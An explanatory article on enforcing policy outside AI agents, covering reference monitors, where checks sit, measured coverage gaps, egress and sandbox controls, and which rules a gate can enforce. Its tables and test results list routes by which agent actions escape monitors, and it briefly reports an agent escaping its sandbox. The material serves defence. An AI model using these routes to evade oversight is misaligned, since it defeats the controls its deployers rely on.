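# What policy enforcement outside an AI model can and cannot secure, and the controls that make up for its limits

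## What an enforcement layer is and what counts as a compensating control

An enforcement layer is software that runs outside an AI model and checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions against a policy. It can allow an item, change it, hold it for human review, or block it. A language model on its own only produces text, so a mistake results in a bad answer. When other software acts on that text, by sending an email or changing a file, a mistake has effects beyond the answer, and most organisations want a more reliable safeguard than the model's good behaviour before that software acts.

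The model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training. Inference is the computation that uses the trained model to turn an input into an output. The input for a given task, including both text and data, is called the context. A program called the harness passes the context to the model and carries out the tool calls in the model's output. A tool call is a structured request to use a program or service, such as the name of an email tool with an address and a message.

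An enforcement layer acts on what enters and leaves a model, not on the computation inside it. A deployer (the organisation that builds a service on a model) therefore needs to know which harms a check can recognise in those inputs and outputs, and what to put in place for the others.

In an invented example, a company gives its customer-support staff an AI assistant. The assistant uses a general model, run by an outside provider, that was fine-tuned (trained further) on several years of old support tickets until it had learned the company's products and house style. It has three tools, which let it read customer records, send email, and upload reports to an outside service that the company has approved. The tickets are full of names, addresses and complaints, and the model's weights may now contain some of that information.

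### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email a customer, Ms Okafor, a summary of her open refund and to add the case to the weekly report. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) sets out the main loop of an open-source harness as an algorithm. A harness of that kind would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. The harness builds the context from the employee's request, the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools and any relevant stored notes. An enforcement point (a place where one check happens) can sit here and remove a card number before the model reads it.
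2. The model runs inference on the context. An outside layer has no enforcement point in this step; it has the input and the result.
3. The model returns either a final reply or one or more proposed tool calls. Here the first proposal is to read Ms Okafor's record. The harness puts the proposal into a standard form and rejects it if it is malformed.
4. A policy engine decides on the call. Agentao's decision function takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the active policy, and returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or ask a person. This is the enforcement point that most people have in mind when they talk about guarding an agent.
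5. The harness executes the permitted call. The tool can have its own enforcement point, such as a database that refuses accounts without the right permission.
6. The result comes back, and the harness formats it, cleans it and adds it to the context. A check here can strip fields that the task does not need.
7. The loop returns to inference, once for the email and once for the upload, until the model produces text without a tool call. That text is the reply, and a last enforcement point can sit between it and the employee.

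Jin and colleagues' algorithm makes no policy decision at that last step, so a response without tool calls goes straight back to the user. That is reasonable for a harness meant for a person's own machine, where the reader of the reply usually owns the data. The support assistant's company would have to add its own check. A denial also does not end the turn, because the harness writes it into the context and the model can then propose something else.

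The order of the rules matters too. Agentao's procedure first denies a fixed set of unsafe actions, then applies the restrictions of the current run, then the rules of the host application and the chosen permission mode. If no rule matches, it asks a person to confirm the call if the tool is flagged for confirmation, and otherwise allows it. Jin and colleagues say the design fails closed when authority is ambiguous, but the procedure as printed allows calls to a registered tool that has no confirmation flag and no rule covering it.

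Security engineers separate the component that decides whether an action is allowed (the policy decision point) from the component that sits in the action's path and enforces the decision (the policy enforcement point). The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece, applies this division to AI agents. The two can fail separately. For example, a policy engine may have a correct rule about uploads while another route to the reporting service has no enforcement point. One engine can also serve many enforcement points, and Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes its open-source product this way. The engine attaches to the hooks in existing agent frameworks and intercepts actions before they run. Microsoft reports a delay below 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of decisions. If the company's figure is roughly right, simple rules add too little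 delay to justify leaving them out. A check that needs a second model to read the text, or a person to approve it, takes far longer.

### The reference monitor

The standard test for such a layer comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs on it. An AI agent influenced by hostile text poses a similar problem because it, too, already has access.

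The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device. It compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson draws the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. The support assistant's row would have "read" under customer records, "send" under email and "upload" under the reporting service, and its other cells would be empty.

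Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof. If the programs it governs can alter it, its answers are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. The current name for this is complete mediation: every relevant action passes through an enforcement point.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that cover it completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

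The second requirement has a consequence for any program that may skip the check. Anderson reasons that such a program becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself meet the other two requirements. It joins what engineers now call the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. If a nightly job at the support company sends files to the reporting service without passing through the layer, that job is in the trusted base, even if nobody intended it to be.

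Anderson applies the test to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But user programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. If the operating system is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

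The panel was also sceptical of adding security to a finished system, and an enforcement layer around a model is such an addition. But it thought a system that only answers database queries could be made secure on an existing machine if a monitor checked every access and users could do nothing except query, though a trap door in the underlying software would remain a risk. The support assistant, with its three fixed tools, resembles this query system, while a coding assistant that can run any command resembles the general-purpose machine that the panel considered beyond repair.

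Anderson leaves it to other safeguards to establish who the user is, provide physical security, protect the lines between users and the system, and deal with hardware faults. Someone who logs in to the support assistant with a stolen staff account therefore gets the decisions that would be correct for the employee it belongs to.

### Why a rule in the prompt does not qualify

The easiest way to give a model a policy is to write it into the standing instructions, for instance "never send one customer's details to another". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) assess this and other agent defences against Anderson's requirements in *Ring-0 by Default*, and a rule in the prompt fails all three. It can be bypassed, because the model may not follow it. It can be tampered with, because it reaches the model in the same input as the data it is meant to govern, and hostile text in that data can override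 it. Nobody can verify it, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour cannot be inspected the way a short program can.

Training a model to rank some instructions above others partly meets the first requirement and meets neither of the other two. Hooks that intercept tool calls meet the first two requirements and partly meet the third. A sandbox, which confines the whole agent to a restricted part of the machine, meets all three. Li and colleagues base these ratings on argument about where each defence sits, and they report no attack success rates. A sentence in the prompt may well work in most ordinary conversations and takes almost no effort to keep, but the company can't count on it against text written to defeat it.

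Li and colleagues call moving the check outside the model "necessary but not sufficient". An external engine is always invoked only if somebody builds and maintains a system in which nothing reaches a real resource without passing through the engine. The Next Web's piece takes this for granted, but Li and colleagues found coding agents in which a second tool could complete an action the first had blocked. They add that a monitor which is itself a model still reads text that the monitored agent controls.

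### Two threats that start inside the model

If the company gets all of this right, its layer can establish that the support assistant may send email to Ms Okafor. That permission doesn't show whether the assistant arrived at the message honestly or whether the message reveals something it should not.

Inference manipulation means interfering with the model's computation or its result, either through material the model reads or through changes to its weights or serving software. A customer might put text in a support ticket that leads the assistant to misstate a refund. Someone with access to the model's files might alter the weights to produce a similar error. In both cases, the policy may permit every tool call that follows.

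Disclosure is the release of protected information through an output, whether the output copies the information, rewords it, encodes it or lets a reader infer it. The email to Ms Okafor goes to the right address through the right tool, but its second paragraph describes another customer's dispute. The assistant may have just read that customer's record, or the detail may come from an old ticket the model was trained on. The remedies differ because the company can keep a record out of the context but cannot so easily remove what a trained model learned from a ticket.

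Builders of enforcement layers tend to say what their systems do not protect against. Jin and colleagues treat the model as unreliable but not malicious, and place the host application and the enforcement mechanism in the trusted base. They say Agentao does not address training-time attacks (tampering with the data or process used to train the model), model extraction (copying the model or closely imitating it), or general resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions. It also does not defend against a fully compromised host or guarantee that an external service behaves correctly after the runtime has authorised a request. This last limit matters for the support company's reporting service.

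The threats Agentao is meant to handle include hostile instructions in documents and leaks from stored memory. Its runtime limits the consequences through permissions, narrower memory and redaction, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before. One threat model can't establish a general practice, but Li and colleagues, who compare agents with operating systems across 116 mechanisms, also leave the model itself out of scope. This is hard to avoid because a runtime layer takes no part in training, and the individual queries someone uses to imitate a model can look like ordinary use. The support assistant, for example, was fine-tuned on the old tickets before the layer had anything to check.

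### What counts as a compensating control

When an expected safeguard is absent or cannot work, an organisation can look for a different one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such substitutes compensating controls. The glossary entry for its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited as SP 800-53, defines them as security and privacy controls "employed in lieu of the controls in the baselines" that "provide equivalent or comparable protection for a system or organization". A baseline is the set of controls that NIST specifies as a starting point for a class of system.

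That leaves open what makes protection comparable. The payment-card industry has had to settle this for its auditors, and the most usable criteria are in the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) from PCI SSC, the council that maintains the industry's security standards. An organisation may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement as written. The control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements, and address the additional risk that comes from not meeting the original one. It must also work now and in future, so it cannot make up for a task the organisation has already missed.

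The standard's example for "above and beyond" concerns administrators' passwords, which must be encrypted when sent over the network. A company that cannot encrypt them might point to its complex passwords and its lockout after failed attempts. Under the standard, these do not qualify, because they do not stop someone from intercepting a password and the company is already required to have them. In a second example, a supplier has not yet issued a fix for a vulnerable network interface. The company can qualify by combining three measures: separating that part of the network, letting only the necessary devices connect, and monitoring all traffic to the interface.

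The organisation records the constraint, the objective of the original control, the added risk, and how it tested and will maintain the substitute. An assessor reviews the substitute every year. In guidance from June 2026, PCI SSC stressed that an assessor who helped design a control cannot also assess it.

These criteria depend little on card data. The support company's objective might be to keep each customer's information from reaching other customers, and the expected control might be a check on outgoing email that catches every breach. The constraint is technical, because a check on text won't recognise every rewording. One candidate for a compensating control is to let the assistant read only the record of the customer whose case is open. This keeps other customers' records out of the context, so they are protected even when the email check misses something. It doesn't protect information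 in the old tickets the model was trained on, which needs a separate control. Any such candidate would need testing to establish whether it meets the criteria.

A second email filter of the same kind is a weaker proposal. Suppose each filter misses 10 percent of violations. If their misses are independent, the pair lets through 1 percent, but if both miss the same reworded violations, the pair still lets through 10 percent. Two filters that check the same text in the same way will probably let through closer to 10 percent. The second filter may be worth having, but it only adds more of a control that was already inadequate.

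Accepting the risk means the company knows about the gap and runs the assistant anyway. This can be sound when the possible harm is small, and some acceptance is unavoidable because every control leaves some risk. But acceptance doesn't make the harm less likely or smaller, and it is easy to mistake for a control. For example, a company whose staff handbook only encourages people to look over the assistant's emails has mostly accepted the risk without recording that decision. Requiring an employee to approve each email before it is sent would be a control, and the company could measure how many bad emails still get through.

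## Which actions the layer can see

A check covers only the actions that pass through it. Even a good policy therefore can't meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked if actions can take a route around the monitor. If an upload avoids every enforcement point, the layer can neither apply its rule about uploads nor log the upload.

A deployer can put the check in three main places. A network gateway sits between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. A harness check runs just before the harness carries out a tool call. A kernel check runs in the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

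*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares the information available at each place. The table below applies this comparison to a small job in which the assistant reads the weekly report from a file on its own machine and uploads it to the reporting service.

| Place of the check | Reading the report file | Uploading the report |
|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Nothing, because the read stays on the machine | The whole request, including the tool's name and the report's text, if the upload goes through the gateway; otherwise nothing |
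| Harness | The tool's name, the file path and the session so far, if the harness handles the read as a tool call | The tool's name, its arguments and the session so far; nothing about a connection that another program opens by itself |
| Kernel | A process opened the file at this path | A process connected to this address; no content, and no link to a tool or session |

The kernel check covers the most programs but has the least information. It can enforce the rule "connect only to the reporting service" on every program on the machine. It cannot enforce "upload only the weekly report", because it has no access to the content, and its records mix the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs. A gateway has the text it needs to apply the second rule, but it may still fail to recognise a secret in a permitted upload. None of the three has access to the model's activations, the intermediate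 numbers the model computes during inference.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, an open-source measurement framework, to find out which of an agent's actions a control evaluates. They first listed 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, based on routes they found in existing harnesses. Two AI models also proposed their own lists and reviewed the others. The resulting list is careful but not proven complete.

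The first of the eight placements has no check. Three use a gateway, either alone, with a block on all other outgoing traffic, or with both that block and every local tool server routed through the gateway. Three involve the harness, using its own permission rules, those rules plus a gateway, or a policy engine inside the harness's process. The last puts the check in the kernel.

For each path and placement, Toyoda and colleagues work out from the design whether the action crosses an enforcement point, escapes it, or runs into a block outside the policy, such as a closed network. Some answers depend on how the deployer connects the parts. These are their derived results for the most complete gateway, the harness's permission rules, and the kernel:

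| Path | Gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | Missed | Checked | Missed |
| File or network operation that the harness process performs itself | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Program that the harness starts | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
| Local helper program that acts or passes traffic on | Missed | Missed | Checked |
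| Call to a tool server over the web protocol HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server through a pipe | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Task handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job left with a scheduler or background service | Missed | Missed | Depends |
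| Program that keeps running after the tool call returns | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Effect produced from the model's output without a tool call | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Missed | Missed | Checked |

Enforcement placed anywhere below the kernel misses five paths: the harness process's own file and network operations, local helpers, scheduled jobs, programs that outlive the call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Scheduled jobs and programs that outlive the call escape because they act after the check has run. For example, a harness check can approve the start of a program, but it doesn't run again when that program acts an hour later.

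The derived counts also show that positions covering more paths have less information about what each action means. A plain gateway checks one path for certain and has the full content of each request. The harness's permission rules check five paths and have the tool's name, its arguments and the session. The kernel position covers 13 paths but has only file paths, network addresses and the history of each process.

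Toyoda and colleagues give the file tools of Claude Code, a coding agent, as an example of operations that a harness check misses. Yet their own example of a harness check inspects the tool name and path of a file read. Whether the check covers a file read seems to depend on whether a particular harness sends its file tools through the permission step, so a deployer would have to test its own harness.

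They also conclude that combining placements below the kernel adds detail to the checks but no coverage. This follows directly for the five paths that all of those placements miss, but it is too strong as a general claim. Their table marks a tool that calls another tool server as "depends" for a gateway alone, but as missed when the gateway is combined with the harness's rules. Combining them shouldn't make that path harder to check. Adding a network block to a harness check would also stop direct connections that the harness check misses.

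### What the test runs measured

The second stage of guardscope tests these predictions on running systems. Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness, without a live model, so that every run contained the same actions. A separate sensor recorded kernel activity during each run. An action counted as bypassing the control if it appeared in the sensor's record but the control had made no decision on it. A denial counted only if the sensor's record showed no trace of the action. This makes the measurement much stronger than a vendor's log, which can only list the actions the vendor's product received.

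The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through a local pipe, operations by the harness process itself, and direct network connections. The runs tested only one of the five paths that escape every placement below the kernel. The claim that the other four escape comes from the design analysis, which may well be right, but nobody has measured those paths with this method.

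The predictions held within those bounds. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, set up as a plain gateway, recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. Blocking other outgoing traffic stopped both direct network actions. Routing the local tool servers through the gateway extended coverage to the remaining tool calls. Together, the harness's rules and a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including file writes, program launches and access to credentials, took effect without a policy decision. The counts for a plain gateway were the same on a second, independently written harness.

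ActPlane, the only kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, covered fewer actions than the table of derived results suggests. It attaches to hooks, the points in the kernel where added code can inspect an operation. ActPlane evaluated seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network action that its hooks did not cover. The figure of 13 paths describes what a control in that position could cover with the right hooks. ActPlane also failed to load on two other kernel versions.

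In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their own control on 190 short action sequences, which they generated from 38 rules taken from coding projects. Of these sequences, 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three kinds of check at the tool call detected 34–40%. The tool-call checks caught almost none of the violations when the forbidden effect happened inside a subprocess or behind a harmless-looking command. This is compatible with guardscope's result, because ActPlane follows programs and files well, and those were the actions it did evaluate in Toyoda and colleagues' runs.

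According to an AI judge, ActPlane also wrongly stopped or redirected 18 of the 76 sequences that complied with the rules, or about 24%. The three tool-call checks did slightly worse, with 24 to 28. Nearly all of ActPlane's errors of this kind came from rules that an AI model had written too broadly. Letting that model revise the rules once after seeing the missed violations raised detection to 94.7%, but that figure comes from the same violations, so it doesn't show how well the revised rules would detect new ones. ActPlane added only 1.9% to 8.4% to the running time when rules were loaded but none fired.

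Guardscope measures coverage but not the quality of decisions. It counts an action as checked even if a badly written policy then allows it. The single denial in the kernel run shows only that ActPlane can stop an action.

### The limits Microsoft states for its toolkit

Coverage also depends on what a vendor means by governing an agent. Microsoft advertises that its toolkit evaluates "every tool call, resource access, and inter-agent message" before execution. Toyoda and colleagues' runs suggest that this means every action that reaches the toolkit. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is far more candid than the advertisement, and deployers should read it first. The page is undated and still describes version 4.0 of the toolkit as planned, so anyone running a later version should check whether each limit still applies.

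The toolkit governs an agent's actions but not its reasoning. It can block a call that deletes a file, but it does not detect when hostile text has changed the agent's reasoning or when a permitted message contains an invented fact. It also evaluates each call separately. In Microsoft's example, a policy lets an agent read a database and post to a chat service, and the agent uses both permissions to post the customer list in a public channel. Both calls passed through the enforcement point, so placing it better would not have prevented the leak. Similar gaps exist for the documents an agent retrieves and the credentials it keeps after a task.

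The audit log records attempts and decisions but doesn't verify what happened afterwards. If the log shows the support assistant's email to Ms Okafor as allowed and executed, the company still doesn't know whether it arrived. Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that the same logs record execution outcomes, but this may mean only the reply a tool returns. A tool can report success even when the agent's goal has failed. The limits page gives the example of a web service that returns out-of-date data. To check what happened, the company can compare the log with a record from the affected system, in this case the mail server.

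The most consequential limit is that the toolkit allows every action when no policy is loaded. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, requires this behaviour. A developer can therefore install the toolkit, forget the policy files, and still have a dashboard that shows the agent as governed. The draft does require the engine to deny an action when a policy fails to load or an evaluation goes wrong, so a damaged policy file stops the agent.

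The draft has two clauses on errors from external policy services, and they appear to conflict. In one, the engine falls back on the default action if every such service returns an error, and the default is to allow unless the deployer has changed it. In the other, the engine denies the action whenever an error occurs in communicating with them. The clauses may be compatible, but a company that relies on an external service should switch it off in a test to see whether the engine allows or denies actions.

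Strict mode, which Microsoft recommends for production, closes most of this gap by denying any action without an explicit rule. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a permissive mode meant for development also allows every action by default, and lists two commands for checking whether any policy is in force. Strict mode takes more work because someone must write a rule for each legitimate action, but for an assistant with three tools this takes an afternoon.

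According to the limits page, the delay below 0.1 milliseconds for simple rules covers only rule evaluation. That is the full overhead for one agent in one process, but Microsoft tells users to expect 5–50 milliseconds for each governed interaction between agents on different machines.

Microsoft says the next version will adopt a new specification with eight interception points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown. Under it, the host program can pass along a record of earlier tool calls, which would allow a single rule to cover both the customer list and the public channel. The rule would work only if the host supplies a complete record. All eight points are in the agent's own loop, so they would still miss a program that keeps running after its tool call ends.

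GitLab's policy enforcement also has a placement gap. *Agent tool governance*, documentation for GitLab's software-development platform, describes rules that let administrators allow a tool, require approval for it, or deny it. GitLab enforces these rules for agent workflows in a programmer's editor but not for workflows on the machines that build and test code automatically, so denying a tool does not block it there.

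### Controls for actions that no check evaluates

A deployer can often limit an action even when the enforcement layer cannot see it. The usual first step is default-deny network egress, which blocks all outgoing connections except those on a list. The rationale, given in the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), is that most changes an agent can make to the outside world eventually need an outgoing request. The survey found only one paper on this control, so the support for it comes mainly from the logic of the design and from engineers' accounts of their own systems.

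*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a typical setup for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. The agent's environment starts with no incoming or outgoing connections. The operator then allows connections to the service that looks up internet names, the agent's gateway, and a short list of external hosts, often just the model provider. The list has to use host names because the numerical addresses behind them change. Environments that execute code usually get no external access. If a task needs it, the access must be requested and approved, and the traffic goes through a proxy, a server that relays and examines it.

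For the support assistant, the list might contain the model provider, the customer database, the mail server and the reporting service. A background program could still run without a policy check, but it could not send the customer list to any other address.

The block has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes the training of coding agents, notes that a model can read and change settings that only direct traffic to a proxy, so its designers enforce the rule in the network itself. A proxy on the only open route can apply finer rules. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes one that checks the host, path and type of each request, even when the traffic is encrypted, and that allows model downloads while refusing datasets from the same kind of source. It can apply a looser policy during setup and switch to the agent's policy before the agent's first command. It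 can also log the requests it would refuse without blocking them, which is a sensible way to find legitimate traffic before turning the block on.

Network rules don't prevent local damage, and they allow anything sent to an approved destination. Isolation limits local damage by running the agent and every program it starts in a separate environment with few files, mostly read-only, and no administrator rights. If the weekly report is the only file there, a stray program can damage only that report. A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, gives stronger separation than ordinary process limits. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a start-up time of about 150 milliseconds for one commercial service.

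The remaining risk lies in the isolation engine, which is software with its own flaws and needs updates. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares engines by how much of the host they expose, their history of vulnerabilities and how quickly their makers patch them. *SideKernel* (2026) cites the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because such escapes can happen, containment has to cover every route out of the environment as well as tool calls.

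These restrictions hinder agents more than the checks do. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with an egress list, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The restrictions made seven tasks impossible by design. In many of the other added failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer.

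Removing administrator rights accounts for most or all of the lost success in the two models for which Davidovich and colleagues publish separate figures. In the middle step of the test, the agents lost those rights but kept open network access. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% at that step and to 53.9% under the full policy, which also restricted the network. Grok 4.5's fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, then rose to 74.9% under the full policy. Grok's bill for the 89 tasks rose from about $82 to $123 between the last two steps. With only three trials per task, small differences mean little. An assistant with three fixed tools never needs to install software, so it would probably lose much less than a coding agent.

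Clear refusals may reduce the waste. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, agents went on to comply in 97.7% of detected violations when the denial came with an explanation, compared with 31.4% when they received a generic error. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* also returns the reason immediately, so that tools fail instead of hanging.

A third control is to combine checks that miss different actions. In guardscope's runs, the harness rules covered the seven tool calls and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15. In its own runs, the network block stopped both direct network actions, including the kind that ActPlane missed. Adding it would bring the total to 15, but that figure combines results from separate tests, for a workload that exercised four paths. Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing harness and kernel controls but did not run all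 three as one system. A company that adopts the combination also has to maintain two sets of rules and find staff who can interpret kernel records.

The easiest control is a start-up test, in which the system attempts an action that the policy must refuse and starts the agent only if the action is refused. Guardscope runs such a test before every measurement and also requires the denial to appear in the control's log, because a control can be running before its enforcement works. *Arctic-SWE* has each environment try to reach a few forbidden network addresses and aborts the run if any of them responds. Davidovich and colleagues test every restriction in the same way before each run.

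Such a test would catch a missing policy file under Microsoft's default, whatever the dashboard shows. It covers only the route tested, at the time of the test. The support company would therefore need to attempt at least one forbidden tool call, one forbidden direct connection and one forbidden file operation from a program that the harness has started. It would need to repeat these tests after each change to the tools, the harness or the policy.

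## Which rules the layer can enforce

Even if every one of the assistant's actions passes through an enforcement point, the layer can't enforce every rule. It can easily restrict where an email goes, but restricting what the email reveals is much harder. Some rules can't be enforced by checking only what the assistant does. In the examples below, the support company has also added a fourth tool, which pays refunds.

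### Violations that happen at a definite moment

In computer science, a safety property is a rule whose violations each happen at a definite moment and can't be undone. "Never email anyone except the customer whose case is open" is a safety property, because the first email to anyone else breaks it permanently. "Answer every complaint eventually" is not a safety property, because an answer may still come no matter how long a complaint has waited, so a monitor can never detect a violation.

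Formally, a policy P is a set of permitted action sequences, finite or infinite. P is a safety property if every forbidden sequence starts with a bad prefix, which is a finite series of actions that no continuation can turn into a member of P. A check enforces the policy by refusing any action that would complete a bad prefix.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is stop the program. A layer around an agent works a little differently, because it refuses one action and lets the agent carry on, and many of the actions it allows are irreversible. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a similar result for this case. Ray's gate decides on each action before it takes effect, and it has to meet two conditions:

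- It must be sound, meaning that no series of proposals ever leads to a violation.
- It must be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if everything the agent proposes is permitted. Without this condition, a gate that blocked every action would count as a success.

A gate can meet both conditions if and only if the policy is a safety property that permits at least one sequence, and a program can determine from any finite history whether a bad prefix has occurred. The theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to factual questions, such as whether an address belongs to a customer.

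In the proof, a policy that is not a safety property forbids some endless sequence that has no bad prefix. Each opening part of that sequence could still become a permitted sequence. If the agent proposes the forbidden sequence one action at a time, transparency requires the gate to allow each action, because the actions up to and including it also begin a permitted sequence. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, so it isn't sound.

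Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment and no confirmation ever comes, the agent has broken the rule and the money has already been sent. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to send the confirmation. An edit automaton, a stronger kind of monitor from older theory, could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. That works only if the payment can wait, and it would fail if the confirmation were a receipt the payee sends after being paid.

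Letting the gate replace actions or decide at random doesn't help. Ray treats human approval as equivalent to replacement only if the person never approves a violation, and makes no claims about reviewers who make mistakes.

The usual remedy is to replace the rule with a safety property, such as "make no payment without an earlier confirmation" or "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The second rule still allows one payment to remain unconfirmed forever, which the company may be able to accept.

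### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A safety property can depend on everything that has happened so far. Take a daily cap under which the assistant may pay no customer more than £200 in refunds. A check that looks at each call separately can refuse a refund of £250, but it would allow ten refunds of £100. To enforce the cap, the layer needs a counter for each customer and each day. In Ray's version, the gate allows a payment of *v* to recipient *k* on day *w* only if

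spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*

where *c* is the cap and spent(*k*, *w*) is the total that the gate has already allowed. If Ms Okafor has received £120 today, a refund of £70 brings her total to £190 and passes. Another £20 would bring it to £210, so the gate blocks it. Tomorrow's counter starts at zero, which means the date has to come from a clock that the agent can't set. The cap also leaves the overall total open: refunds to 50 customers could add up to £10,000 in a day, so the company probably wants a second counter for all refunds together.

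Counters can make a policy hard to analyse. A policy's author would like to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since one that cannot is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every policy if the language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. If counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, a program can always answer, though the worst cases may take a lot of computation. Caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access" can all be written in this restricted language, so a company loses little by using it.

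Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a policy language and monitor for permissions that earlier calls can use up. They wrote the monitor's core in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code. In their main example, an agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The agent refers to stored values by handles, so it can't name one text and send another. When it proposes the email, the monitor does the following:

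1. It retrieves the message and the address that the handles stand for.
2. It checks that the message has a "Public" label and came directly from the tool that selects the public fields.
3. It compares the recipient with the address that a designated directory lookup returned.
4. It checks that one send remains on two separate lists, the user's permissions and the application's own limits.
5. It deducts the send from both lists, and only then does the mail tool run.

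If the mail tool fails, the agent doesn't regain its permission to send. This is strict, but an error message doesn't prove that no email went out, and restoring the permission could let the agent send the report twice. However, a temporary fault can then leave the task unfinished. Dyad, an open-source app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues used as a test case, returns the quota when a message fails. That seems fine for chat messages but risky for refunds.

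Agenra's quotas count uses, not amounts of money, and the formal model has no timed reset, so the £200 cap would need a counter like Ray's. Either kind of counter is safe only if the layer processes calls one at a time, which Agenra does with a lock. Otherwise, if two £70 refunds arrive together when Ms Okafor's total is £120, both checks might read £120 and pass, and she would receive £260 in total.

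When a policy has memory, widening a permission can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete file B once, a second lets it delete file A once, and the monitor uses up the first permission that fits each call. Someone then widens the first permission to cover one deletion of either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again under the second permission. A better way of choosing which permission to use up can't fully solve this, because the right choice may depend on calls the agent hasn't made yet.

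Shivakumar and colleagues therefore built a check that compares the old and new policies. They wrote 51 policy revisions to test it. The check certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow working and none of the 30 that broke one. Because they chose the revisions themselves, the result doesn't show how well the check would do on the changes companies make. A certified revision can also be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's quota from one email to two keeps every old workflow working but also allows a second email.

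The proofs don't cover the whole system. They assume that other parts work correctly, including the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, the declarations of what each tool does, and the tool that selects the public fields. The policy can also be missing a rule. In the report task, an attacker's text could pass through the selection tool and reach Alice as a legitimate message, because the policy checked only which tool had produced the message. A further rule about that tool's input blocked this, but someone had to recognize the need for it first.

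### Rules about what an observer could learn

Shivakumar and colleagues also prove that an outgoing message can't have confidential data among its sources unless the data passed through a tool the application trusts to release it. The proof assumes the system tracks every dependency between values. They point out this is "not a noninterference theorem", because it leaves out timing, hidden reads and mistakes in the release tool.

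Noninterference is the property that changing a secret changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. The definition compares two runs that have the same inputs except for the secret:

view(*s*, *x*) = view(*s*′, *x*) for all secrets *s* and *s*′ and all other inputs *x*

Here "view" means everything the observer can see. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs may differ by chance, and the definition then compares the probabilities of each possible view. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name "hyperproperties" for requirements of this kind, which apply to a set of runs taken together. A safety property, by contrast, holds or fails in each run separately.

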